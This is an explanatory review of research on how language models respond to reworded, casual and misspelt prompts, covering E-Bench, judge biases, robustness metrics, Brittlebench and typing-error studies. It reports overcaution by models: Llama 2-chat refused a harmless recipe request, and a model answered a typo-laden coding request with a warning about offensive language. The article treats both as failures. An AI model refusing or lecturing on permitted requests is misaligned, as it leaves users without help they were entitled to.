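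The refusal is absurd, and a user would be right to call it a failure. But the example doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the short prompt also left out that the dish is Georgian and the harmless reason for asking. Either detail might have helped a small model. A fairer short version would have been "Can you give me a recipe for the Georgian dish kubdari?", which is still far shorter than the original.

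In a third example, the spoken version left nothing out and was no less clear than the original, but the model answered only the original. The original asked for popular shows and films in a genre and gave the genre as crime TV shows. The spoken version asked for "hit" shows in the same genre, and the model asked which sub-genre the user meant.

When typing errors caused a failure, it was usually because the model misunderstood the prompt. Given the prompt "Come up with some search queeirs on 6oogle about coidng stuff", the model warned the user about offensive language and suggested searches on mental health. In another prompt, the software changed "moon" to "mon". The researchers acknowledge that a misspelling can change a word's meaning, and even a person may be unsure of the intended word in some damaged prompts.

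The researchers suggest two explanations for Llama 2-chat's weak results, but tested neither. Its safety training may make it refuse too many harmless requests, which fits the kubdari refusal. Or it may have overfitted to AlpacaEval, becoming unusually good at the benchmark's own wording. If the second explanation is right, part of the 10.56-point drop reflects familiarity with the test rather than difficulty with everyday language. Rewording newly written prompts similarly would be a good way to check.

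The researchers sorted only the losses into categories, so this review can explain only losses. They also counted the answers that improved after rewording, to gauge how much the verdicts fluctuate.

### Weaknesses of the design

The researchers chose a separate set of prompts for each kind of rewording, based on length, since an instruction of five words is hard to shorten. The spoken versions all started from instructions of ten words or fewer, while the short versions started from instructions of at least twenty. Llama 2-chat 7b lost 16 points on spoken wording and 6.69 on short versions. The larger drop may mean that spoken wording is harder for the model, or that any rewording of a very short instruction lowers its score.

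The subject matter differs as well. Of the 200 prompts that got a spoken version, 55 came from the Helpful Base collection, compared with 21 of those that got a paraphrase. It is still fair to compare models on the same prompts, and Vicuna 7b lost less than GPT-3.5 on the spoken versions, 1.14 points compared with 6.50. But the design can't show that the spoken style was the reason, rather than the brevity or topics of those prompts. Giving every prompt of medium length all three kinds of rewording would have mostly solved this problem.

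The typing errors are a more serious problem for a benchmark that aims to imitate ordinary users. The researchers had in mind a finger that hits a neighbouring key, or scanning software that confuses similar letters. The methods they chose work differently:

- TextBugger makes changes to characters and to whole words, according to *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025).
- PWWS replaces words and leaves spelling alone. It ranks words by changing or removing each one and measuring the effect on a model's output, as *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) explains.
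- The GAN method uses two competing neural networks to produce text close to the original that still misleads a model.

Because such software looks for damaging changes, the measured drops are probably larger than random errors at the same rate would cause. The manual review may have removed the most obvious word swaps, but the researchers don't report how many changes of each kind remained. They also don't name the model that the software tested for weaknesses. In two of the examples they print, more than one word in ten is changed, with three of eleven words changed in the request about coding and two of fourteen in the Ruby request.

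GPT-4 wrote the rewordings and judged the answers, and was itself tested. Romanou and colleagues warn that a language model's paraphrases may make questions easier by standardising the language, or may suit models that favour machine-written text. In the Anki example, the original sounds more like a person with a broken program, with its stray capital, missing article and lower-case "i". GPT-4 turned it into a neat sentence with a semicolon.

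This may have helped the two OpenAI models, which had the smallest drops on paraphrases. It can't fully explain their results, because GPT-3.5 lost more than any other model on GPT-4's short versions. AlpacaEval's maintainers found that automatic judges tend to favour answers from models similar to themselves. A constant bias would raise GPT-4's score both before and after rewording, so it would have little effect on the drop.

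A judge's bias towards long answers may not cancel out when prompts are reworded, because a casual or clipped prompt may draw a shorter reply, which could then lose even though the model understood the request. In AlpacaEval's tests, the GPT-4 judge preferred the longer answer 68% of the time when the lengths differed noticeably. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. That study used a newer judge and reference model than E-Bench, and an explicit demand for brevity affects length more than a chatty tone does. Still, a shift a tenth that size would exceed GPT-4's drop on any of the three rewordings. E-Bench doesn't report how long the answers were.

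The drop in win rate also depends on the reference model. GPT-4 beat text-davinci-003 so easily that its answers could get noticeably worse and still win, in which case the win rate would not fall. AlpacaEval's maintainers later replaced text-davinci-003 with a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, to make the benchmark more challenging.

Finally, each prompt has only one rewording, and the conversation ends after one answer. A single rewording per prompt gives an average over many requests, but it can't show how much the quality of answers to any one request varies with its wording. Language models can also give different answers to an identical prompt, and the researchers don't report repeating prompts with the same wording to measure how many verdicts change anyway.

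### Which drops could be chance

The benchmark has 200 prompts for each rewording, and the researchers report no margins of error. A rough margin is easy to work out. The standard error is the typical amount by which a score would move if someone drew a different set of prompts of the same kind. For a win rate of 94% on 200 prompts it is

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 200) ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7 points. If the scores before and after rewording came from separate sets of prompts, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.4 points. GPT-4's drop of 1.23 points on paraphrases is only half that.

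This calculation overstates the error, because both scores come from the same 200 requests. A request's difficulty affects both scores alike, so only the prompts whose verdict changed matter, and analyzing the verdicts in pairs would narrow the error. The evidence that paraphrasing hurt GPT-4 at all would still be weak, though. A drop of 1.23 points amounts to two or three prompts out of 200. If three verdicts changed and all three were losses, that would be like three coin tosses coming up the same way, which happens one time in four.

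Pooling the three rewordings gives 600 prompts. GPT-4's average drop of 2.41 points has a standard error of about 1.5 if the scores are treated as independent, so the evidence for a real drop is suggestive but not conclusive. The 0.04-point difference between Vicuna 13b and GPT-4 is meaningless, and Vicuna's small gain on short versions probably is too. Llama 2-chat 7b's drop of 10.56 points is nearly four times its standard error of 2.7. The fall from 94.25% to 58.00% is far too large to be due to chance, whatever caused it.

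AlpacaEval's maintainers found that 150 prompts were enough to tell apart 74 of 78 pairs of models, but many models on that leaderboard had very different win rates. For example, GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons and ChatGPT 86.1%. Detecting a change of one or two points in a single model is much harder, so 200 prompts may not be enough.

### The check against human graders

The researchers tested their judge, GPT-4, against human labels. They picked 20 samples for each condition from four of the models and had doctoral students in the field label them, for a total of 560 labels. When two students disagreed, a third decided. GPT-4's verdicts matched the human labels 89% of the time, and the correlation between the two was 0.68, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relation.

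The 89% agreement somewhat overstates the judge's skill, because graders often agree by chance when one side wins nearly every comparison. Two graders who each picked GPT-4 as the winner at random 94% of the time would agree on about 89% of its answers, so the 95% agreement found for GPT-4 is less impressive than it looks. Chance agreement is much lower for the weaker models, so the agreement found for them is more informative. The correlation is the better single figure, and 0.68 indicates a useful judge with a fair amount of error.

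For comparison, in AlpacaEval's own check, the GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of human graders 69.2% of the time, and individual humans 65.7% of the time. The graders were crowd workers, who AlpacaEval's maintainers thought tended to favour style over factual accuracy. The higher figure in E-Bench may reflect more careful graders, easier comparisons or both.

With 20 answers per condition and model, one label changes the result by five points, so the check is too coarse to confirm drops of one or two points. The researchers describe GPT-4 as quite accurate "apart from length preference", so it is unclear how much of each drop comes from shorter answers. They also don't state whether they gave GPT-4 the original or the changed prompt when it compared two answers. If they gave it the changed one, a typing error could have affected its judgment as well as the tested model's answer.

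It is also unclear what the students graded. In the January 2025 version of *E-Bench*, the table for this check has columns for original and reworded prompts. In the June 2024 version, the same numbers appear under reworded prompts and reworded prompts with typing errors. If the later labels are right, nobody checked GPT-4's verdicts in the condition where its own win rate fell to 58%.

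## How reworded prompts are turned into a score

E-Bench reduces a model's results to two averages and subtracts one from the other. Suppose a much smaller test has four questions, each in two wordings, and every answer is either right (1) or wrong (0):

| Question | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The model gets half the questions right with either wording, so its performance drop is zero. But someone who asks question 2 or 3 will get a right or wrong answer depending on the wording. Several other measures reflect such changes, and which one to use depends on what a person wants to know.

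| What someone may want to know | Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Will average success fall if users write differently from the benchmark? | Performance drop | 0 points |
| How much could a developer gain by choosing one wording for all questions? | Range between the best and worst wording | 0 points |
| How often does the model succeed if every question comes in its worst wording? | Worst-phrasing score | 25% |
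| How often does rewording change whether the answer is right? | Share of questions that flip | 50% |
| How much of the variation in correctness lies within questions? | Brittleness score | 0.5 |

### Drops in points and in percent

Researchers express the performance drop either in points or as a percentage of the original score, as *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, explains. A fall from 80% to 60% and a fall from 40% to 20% are both 20 points, but the model loses a quarter of its successes in one case and half in the other. The relative version has the name performance drop rate:

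performance drop rate = 1 − (score on reworded prompts / score on original prompts)

Zhu and colleagues used this drop rate for PromptRobust. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* that the rate suits attacks better than everyday variation. Attacks seldom improve an answer, but ordinary rewording often does, and the rate measures improvements poorly. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a drop rate of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −700%. The rate is undefined if the original score is zero and the reworded score isn't.

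In one of their examples, Llama 2-chat 13b wrongly answered yes to the question "is the derivative of a continuous function always continuous?" It gave the same answer to two paraphrases and to a version that began with a capital letter. But it correctly answered no when the question was entirely in capitals, and when it began with a capital and had no question mark. This question has no drop rate, and Ackerman and colleagues point out that earlier studies left such cases out of their averages.

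Leaving out undefined drop rates can make the average show a drop that didn't happen. If wording A is the original in the four-question example, the drop rate is 0% for question 1, 100% for question 2 and undefined for question 3. It is 0% for question 4, because Ackerman and colleagues set the rate to 0 when both scores are zero. The average of the three defined values is 33%, although the model did equally well in both wordings.

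A drop of zero, in points or percent, can also mean that a model performs equally poorly with every wording, so the average score should be reported with it. Ackerman and colleagues found, for example, that Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, correctly answered 13% of the factual questions in the PopQA dataset both before and after rewording.

### An effect size for gains and losses

To put gains and losses on the same scale, Ackerman and colleagues propose a statistic called Cohen's *h*:

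*h* = 2 arcsin √(reworded score) − 2 arcsin √(original score)

Dividing Cohen's h by π gives a score between −1 and 1. A fall in success rate from 0.8 to 0.1 scores −0.5, and the opposite rise scores +0.5. For the calculus question, where the original prompt failed and two of five reworded versions succeeded, the score is about +0.44.

The researchers calculate *h* for each question, then average both the signed values and their absolute values. In the four-question example, the signed values are 0, −1, +1 and 0, so their average is 0 and their average absolute value is 0.5. Llama 3 70b showed a similar pattern on PopQA. Its accuracy fell from 37% to 33%, the signed average was −0.04 and the average absolute value was 0.15, so rewording must have helped on some questions and hurt on others.

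The statistic is harder to interpret than a drop in points. A fall from 100% to 95% counts about four and a half times as much as a fall from 50% to 45%, because proportions vary less by chance near 0 or 100%. In both cases, though, users lose five right answers in every hundred. Users can't work out from an average value of 0.15 how many answers changed.

### Best and worst wordings

The range compares whole wordings:

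range = highest average score for any wording − lowest average score for any wording

It is most useful to a developer who wants one template, a fixed text with a gap for each user's question. The range can reach 76 points when only separators, capital letters and spacing change, according to earlier work cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam.

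Studies also use "drop" for something close to a range. Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, measures the drop from the original wording to the worst change in each group, whereas E-Bench averages the drop over all rewordings of one kind. Six kinds of word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by between 0.19 and 6.49 points, with an average of 3.22, and Brittlebench's main results report the drop as 6.49.

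The worst-phrasing score looks for the worst wording of each question separately:

worst-phrasing score = average over questions of the lowest score in any tested wording

In the example, only question 1 passes, so the score is 25%. This measure is for someone who can't control how people write and has to plan for the worst wording. Its best-known use is RobustAlpacaEval, a 2024 benchmark by Cao and colleagues that tests each request in several equivalent versions written by a language model. According to Sadrieh, the gap between the best and worst prompts reached 45.48 points for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, and its score on the worst prompts was as low as 9.38%. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, adds that the worst prompts were often unpredictable, so users could not have learned to avoid them.

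No real group of users meets the worst wording on every request. The score also gets lower, or at best stays the same, each time a researcher adds another wording, so scores from tests with different numbers of wordings are not comparable. Chance alone can push it down a long way. Imagine a model that answers every question correctly 90% of the time however people phrase it. If a researcher tries ten wordings and records one answer to each, the chance that all ten are right is

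0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

The worst-phrasing score would be about 35% and the best-phrasing score close to 100%, a gap of about 65 points even though wording had no effect. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt doesn't have this problem.

### Whether the answer changes

Someone who rephrases a question because the first answer looked doubtful may simply want to know how often the answer will change. One simple measure is the variation ratio:

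variation ratio = 1 − (number of wordings that produce the most common answer / number of wordings)

If seven of ten wordings produce "Paris", the ratio is 0.3, because three of the ten answers differ from the most common one. The calculation doesn't require the right answer, so a company could run it on real requests that nobody has labeled. But a model that answered "Lyon" to all ten wordings of a question about France's capital would also score a perfect 0.

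Errica and colleagues developed two measures of this general kind, sensitivity and consistency. According to Alkaeed, these measures provide information that accuracy doesn't and help developers find difficult examples and problematic categories.

The PromptSensiScore in *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a model's responses to one input vary across equivalent prompts. Some rewordings change the role, use emotional framing or simplify the phrasing. On two open-ended benchmarks, the researchers could afford only three versions of each prompt. That is enough to notice that a request is unstable, but not to estimate well how often it will fail.

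Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) argue for a separate index of this sort in *POSIX*, on the grounds that people would generally prefer the less sensitive of two models with similar benchmark scores. They complain that developers often don't mention sensitivity when they announce new models. Romanou and colleagues say that they focus on whether the answer is right, whereas POSIX focuses on a model's internal processes. An index that uses internal quantities may pick up changes that users never see, which makes it more helpful for finding causes than for describing what users experience.

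When answers are simply right or wrong, some of these indices contain the same information. Suppose that a researcher compares every pair of wordings of a question and counts how often one answer is right and the other wrong. With *k* wordings,

share of pairs that disagree = 2*k* / (*k* − 1) × variance of the scores for that question

For two wordings, the multiplier is 4. If every question has the same number of wordings, models rank in the same order by disagreement as by this variance.

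### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues use that variance to separate hard questions from unstable ones. For right-or-wrong scores with an average of *p*, the variance equals *p*(1 − *p*). They split it in two:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The part between questions measures how much the questions' average scores differ, because the model finds some harder than others. The part within questions measures how much the score on one question changes with its wording. The brittleness score is the second part's share:

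brittleness score = average variance within a question / total variance

In the four-question example, half of the eight answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Questions 1 and 4 have no variance within them, and questions 2 and 3 have 0.25 each:

average variance within a question = (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.125

The questions' averages are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the variance of these four numbers is also 0.125. The two parts add up to 0.25, so the brittleness score is 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5. To combine several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues divide the sum of the within-question variances by the sum of the total variances.

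Because the score is a share, it can make a good model look bad. Suppose that 100 questions each come in many wordings. Model C answers 90 of them correctly in every wording and the other 10 correctly in half of the wordings. Model D also answers 10 questions correctly in half of the wordings, but it gets 50 right in every wording and 40 wrong in every wording.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
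| Average score | 95% | 55% |
| Questions that change with wording | 10 | 10 |
| Average variance within a question | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Total variance | 0.0475 | 0.2475 |
| Brittleness score | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The models have the same number of unstable questions, but model C's brittleness score is five times as high because it consistently fails so few questions. A perfect model has no brittleness score, since its total variance is zero. Romanou and colleagues describe a similar effect in benchmarks. They attribute high brittleness scores to saturation, meaning that many models have reached a similar level of competence on the task.

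The variance within questions has the opposite bias if reported alone, because a question that the model always gets wrong adds nothing to it. Sadrieh therefore also averages over only the questions that the model answers correctly in at least one wording, so that a model can't improve its result by failing consistently. In the four-question example, this removes question 4 and raises the figure from 0.125 to 0.167.

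### Why one wording isn't best for everything

If one wording were always better than another, users could learn it and developers could build it into their products. Sadrieh tests this idea by comparing the range of the averages with the range for each question:

interaction fraction = 1 − (range of the wordings' averages / average range within a question)

The fraction is 0 if one wording is best on every question and another is worst on every question. In the four-question example, the two wordings do equally well on average, so the range of the averages is 0. The range is 1 within questions 2 and 3 and 0 within the other two, so the average range within a question is 0.5 and the fraction is 1. If wording A had succeeded on questions 2 and 3 and wording B had failed on both, the range of the averages would also have been 0.5 and the fraction would have been 0.

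The fraction averaged 54% across 11 datasets and four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The thesis calls this a share of "per-example variability", but its formula gives a share of the gap between the best and worst wordings, not of variance. A comparison of averages would therefore have missed more than half of that gap. A developer who replaced the worst template with the best would improve results on some questions and worsen them on others.

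The fraction varied widely between tasks. It averaged more than 70% for ANLI, in which the model judges whether one statement follows from another, and for WiC, in which it judges whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. It was only 15% for HellaSwag, in which the model chooses a sensible continuation, and where a few templates did badly on nearly all examples. The fraction was also lower in larger models. In the Qwen family, it fell from 66% at 0.6 billion parameters to 41% at 8 billion.

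Some of this interaction may come from guesswork. A model that hardly understands a task may guess differently when the template changes, without any template being better overall. This would produce a fraction close to 1, which would fit the smallest model's high values, including 93% on WiC. The finding is therefore good evidence against a universally best wording, but it doesn't show that each question has a suitable wording that someone could find.

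### Random variation between runs

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer now and a wrong one later. The results in the four-question example could have come from a model that has an even chance on questions 2 and 3 in either wording. With repeated runs, the total variance has three parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance due to wording + variance between runs

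Romanou and colleagues ran each version of each question once, so they can't separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. They therefore treat their estimate of variance within questions as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

Many researchers use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. This removes most of the randomness but can exaggerate small shifts in probability. If a rewording lowers the probability of the right answer from 51% to 49% and there is only one alternative, a greedy model switches from the right answer to the wrong one. A user of a service that samples its answers would hardly notice the difference.

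Repeating each prompt helps separate the effect of wording from chance, but ten runs per wording can be too few. Suppose a model answers correctly nine times out of ten with one wording and six times out of ten with another. If its true success rate were 75% with both wordings, a gap at least this large would still appear about 19% of the time. Repetition also doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, which limits what E-Bench can show with 200 prompts for each rewording.

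Long answers are harder to compare because they differ in many harmless ways. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed a test for whether a changed prompt shifts the answers by more than random variation would. It has four steps:

1. Collect several answers to the original prompt and equally many to the reworded one.
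2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Calculate how similar the original answers are to one another and how similar they are to the answers to the reworded prompt.
3. Measure how far these two sets of similarities differ.
4. Mix all the answers, divide them at random into two groups and measure the difference again. Repeat this many times.

If wording has no effect, the real division should look like a random one. The *p*-value, the chance of a difference this large if wording makes no difference, is

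*p* = (1 + number of random divisions with at least as large a difference) / (1 + number of random divisions)

If none of 99 random divisions produces a difference as large as the real one, *p* is 0.01. A researcher who tests twenty harmless rewordings at the usual 5% level should expect about one false positive, and Rauba and colleagues include a correction for this.

The test only detects changes in the output, so it needs no correct answers but could flag a rewording that improved the advice. It also depends on the embeddings, which should represent "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" as equivalent. They might also represent prescriptions for 5 mg and 50 mg as nearly equivalent, although that difference could kill a patient.

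### When the scoring rule makes the mistake

A model may also give a correct answer in a form the scoring software doesn't accept. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this accounts for much of the sensitivity earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, which changed the instructions, the option labels and the way of asking for an answer. They compared rigid scoring rules with a model judge that saw the correct answer and decided whether the reply matched it.

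For multiple-choice questions, the rigid rule compared the probabilities a model gave to the listed options. Under this rule, the accuracy of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the school science questions in ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with the rule and only half a point with the judge. The paper also reports a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, which is impossible with a standard deviation that small and may be a misprint for 1.7.

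Hua and colleagues also measured whether the ranking of models survived a change of template. They used Spearman's rank correlation:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*K*(*K*² − 1))

Here *K* is the number of models. A value of 1 means two templates rank the models identically. With four models, swapping two that are next to each other in the ranking lowers the value to 0.8. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with the rigid rule to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so changing the template still reordered the models quite often.

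A judge isn't always necessary. On a mathematics benchmark, where the software could recognise equivalent expressions, the correlation was about 0.96 with either method. The problem is crude rules, rather than automatic rules in general.

The human check in the same study supports a more modest conclusion than Hua and colleagues draw from it. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions the verdict was the same every time, whether right or wrong, which they take as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But the verdict changed at least once for the other 27%, and for 48% of the questions from GPQA. Averages can stay stable while the verdicts on many questions change, as in the four-question example, and those changes matter to a person who asks only one question.

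The study also doesn't test typing errors or slang, because its templates changed the instructions and kept the content of each task fixed. Its results are strong evidence against some earlier measurements of sensitivity to templates, but they provide much less evidence that models stay reliable when users phrase the question itself differently.

Sadrieh has the opposite worry, that comparing the probabilities of listed answers can hide sensitivity. The right option may stay slightly ahead of the others in every wording while the text that the model would actually write changes a lot. Both objections can hold, since the method can err in either direction. But Sadrieh's preferred score measures how much of the expected answer's text appears in the same order in the reply, so it can penalise a correct answer that is worded differently. Part of the 54% may therefore come from the scoring method.

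Sometimes the rewording changes the question. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which the original prompt asks at which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and the expected answer is Khartoum. The supposedly equivalent version asks for the "geographical location". Llama 3.1 replied with "Sudan's confluence", which the researchers count as a failure. The reply is vague, but the new question no longer asks for a city. A better judge wouldn't fix this if it compared the reply only with "Khartoum".

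A strict scoring rule is right when the format of the answer matters. In one of Alkaeed's examples, a prompt describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis in JSON, a format that other software can read, under the labels "answer" and "explanation". When the prompt's vocabulary was changed, the model still gave the correct diagnosis, but under the label "My answer is". A doctor could still read the diagnosis, but a program that looked for "answer" would not find it.

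Brittlebench's multiple-choice tests let the model reason freely but mark a correct answer wrong if it is outside a particular tag. This scoring is reasonable when software depends on the tag, but too harsh when a person is reading the answer in a chat. Separate scores for content and format would let each kind of user see the failures that affect them.

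## Controlled tests of typing errors and paraphrases on recent models

Two studies from 2026 made changes like E-Bench's to the prompts of newer models, and in both of them misspelt words still cost the models right answers. Romanou and colleagues built Brittlebench at Meta to apply 15 kinds of change to existing benchmarks. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, concentrated on typing errors and looked for their effects inside the model. (They are not the team behind PromptRobust.)

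### What Brittlebench changes

The October 2026 version of Brittlebench sorts its changes into four groups:

- Word-level changes are typing errors, missing small words such as "of" and "to", spaces around punctuation, random runs of spaces, words run together and words split in two.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or new lines before and after the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
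- Paraphrasing changes the vocabulary, changes the sentence structure or rewords the question freely.

Ordinary users make typing errors, leave out small words and choose their own phrasing, but hardly any of them type five quotation marks at each end of a question. The software's typing errors are also much denser than most people's. It leaves equations intact but alters each word with a probability of one half, so a 20-word question would have about ten misspelt words.

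Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt still contains the information needed to reach it. They checked the four changes most likely to fail this test: typing errors, missing small words, merged words and split words. They used GPT-5 to compare 2,400 changed questions with the originals, and it found five failures. In these, the software had altered words the answer depended on, for example by splitting "greater than" or deleting an "of" that related two quantities. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94% of the time.

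The check shows that the damaged questions still contain enough information to answer them, but it is weaker evidence of how hard they are to read. The experts and GPT-5 saw each question next to its original, and a misspelt word is easy to decipher right after reading the correct spelling. A stricter check would give people only the damaged questions and measure how many they answered correctly.

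The main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU, ARC and GPQA test academic and scientific knowledge, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and MathQA and LogiQA test mathematics and logic. The models are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

### Large drops from typing errors, mostly small ones from paraphrases

Beside Brittlebench's largest drop in each group, this table gives the average drop, which follows from the researchers' separate results for each change.

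| Group | Claude Opus 4.5, largest drop | Claude Opus 4.5, average drop | GPT-5, largest drop | GPT-5, average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level (6 changes) | 6.49 | 3.22 | 9.32 | 5.53 |
| Padding (3 changes) | 1.87 | −0.20 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Augmentation (3 changes) | 1.56 | 1.04 | 4.75 | 4.28 |
| Paraphrasing (3 changes) | 0.38 | 0.13 | 5.66 | 5.01 |

All figures are in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks. The word-level group contains twice as many changes as any other, so it has more chances to include a very harmful one, which can make its largest drop bigger. Word-level changes hurt Claude more than paraphrases did, whether measured by the largest drop or the average. For GPT-5, the largest drop was far bigger for word-level changes than for paraphrases, but the average drops were only half a point apart.

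A model's largest drop can also come from a change that users rarely make. Claude's largest drop, 6.49 points, came from random runs of spaces, compared with 4.28 points from typing errors and 4.56 from missing small words. GPT-5 dropped most with typing errors, by 9.32 points, and then with missing small words, by 8.34. The drops from missing small words may be more worrying for everyday use, because people used to search engines often leave those words out.

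GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its scores don't represent the model at its best. Strangely, ten quite different changes, from adding a persona to splitting a word, each lowered its score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points. Even putting spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.68 points, compared with 0.19 for Claude. Padding had almost no effect, which is evidence against the idea that GPT-5 loses accuracy whenever a question departs from its usual form. The pattern might instead come from some difference between batches of runs, which is hard to rule out because the researchers ran each version only once.

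GPT-5's result on paraphrases is also uncertain because the drop varied widely between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's largest drop was 0.69 to 12.35 points, compared with 0 to 1.49 points for Claude's.

The open-weight models mostly responded to paraphrases as Claude did. None of the six lost more than 1.18 points on any kind of paraphrase, and all three kinds raised Llama 3.1 8b's score, by 1.8 to 3.2 points. This is good evidence that fluent rewording does little harm to most of these models on multiple-choice questions. It is weaker evidence about how they handle users' own wording, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and a model's prose may be easier to read than a person's. But according to Romanou and colleagues, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that older models consistently did worse on MMLU when people had paraphrased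 the instructions.

Brittlebench also found that a single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, a count that excludes the two commercial models. This figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because six models form 15 pairs and the order changes if just one pair switches places. If two neighbours in a ranking of six swap, the rank correlation with the old order is still 0.94. Typing errors produced an average correlation of 0.82, roughly what three such swaps would give. Some of the models scored close enough to swap easily. Llama 3.1 70b and Llama 3.3 70b, for example, were less than two points apart on the original questions.

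Two changes together usually lowered scores more than one did. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to MMLU questions for Qwen3 8b, and some pairs lowered its score by as much as 45 points. These results make GPT-4's steep drop in E-Bench on reworded requests with typing errors look less like an anomaly. But the pairs in Brittlebench include unnatural changes such as padding, and the researchers tested them on only one fairly small model.

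### Fewer errors, larger drops

Zhu and colleagues altered far fewer words. Their software picks a fixed share of the words in a prompt, usually a tenth, and makes one error in each. It either replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, so that "explains" becomes "expkains", or swaps two adjacent letters, so that "melted" becomes "meltde". In a separate condition, it inserts spoken fillers such as "um" and "you know" without changing the original words.

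The tests use four benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (questions about everyday physical tasks), HellaSwag (finding a sensible continuation of a text), and GSM8K (school math word problems). The table gives average accuracy across all four, with errors in a tenth of the words.

| Model | Original prompts | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
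| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9b | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

The OpenAI models answered only 100 questions per benchmark, or 400 in all. That is enough to establish that neighbouring-key errors hurt GPT-5.4, whose score fell by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with reasoning. If the scores before and after the errors came from separate sets of questions, the standard errors of these drops would be about 2.4 and 2.6 points.

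GPT-5.4's drops with and without reasoning differ by 5.4 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 on the same assumption. That isn't enough to establish Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning made the model more fragile. Much of the difference comes from HellaSwag, where neighbouring-key errors lowered the model's score by 23 points with reasoning and 6 without. In Brittlebench, asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step slightly reduced its average drop under three word-level changes, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Together, the two results suggest that reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model from typing errors, but they leave open whether it makes a model more fragile.

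Average accuracy across the four open-weight models in the main experiment fell as errors increased, from 74% on clean prompts to below 40% when 30% of the words contained an error. The drop was largest in mathematics. The models solved 61.9% of the GSM8K problems when 5% of the words contained neighbouring-key errors, and 19.1% when 30% did.

Spoken fillers did almost no harm to the same four models. At the usual rate of a tenth, the largest drop for any model on any benchmark was 1.9 points, and in several cases the score rose slightly. The researchers didn't test fillers on GPT-5.4. E-Bench's spoken versions lowered Llama 2-chat 7b's score by 16 points, but they replaced the original vocabulary and sentence structure, whereas fillers leave every word of the request in place. A model can therefore handle fillers well and still have trouble with the way people talk.

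### How a misspelt word could mislead a model

Zhu and colleagues attribute the contrast to how text is split into tokens. A common word is usually one token or a few familiar ones, but a misspelling often breaks it into pieces that rarely appeared together in the model's training data. In their account, these pieces carry the wrong content and draw attention away from the rest of the prompt. A filler also adds tokens, but they are familiar and leave the tokens of the original request unchanged.

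In one example, Llama 3.1 8b correctly answered 14 to a mathematics problem about people's ages. When neighbouring-key typing errors lengthened the prompt from 48 to 63 tokens, the model answered 4, a number it had copied from the problem. In the layers that the researchers examined, 67% of the model's attention went to the damaged tokens.

A single example can't establish the cause, so the researchers tried to repair the two kinds of damage separately. They recorded how the model distributed its attention over the clean prompt and imposed that pattern while it read the misspelt one. In another condition they replaced the numerical representations of the damaged tokens with those of the clean tokens. In a third condition they did both. They measured success as

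recovery = (accuracy after repair − accuracy with errors) / (accuracy on clean prompts − accuracy with errors)

A recovery of 100% means that the repair undid all the damage, and a negative value means that it made things worse. These are the results for 100 GSM8K problems per condition with swapped letters:

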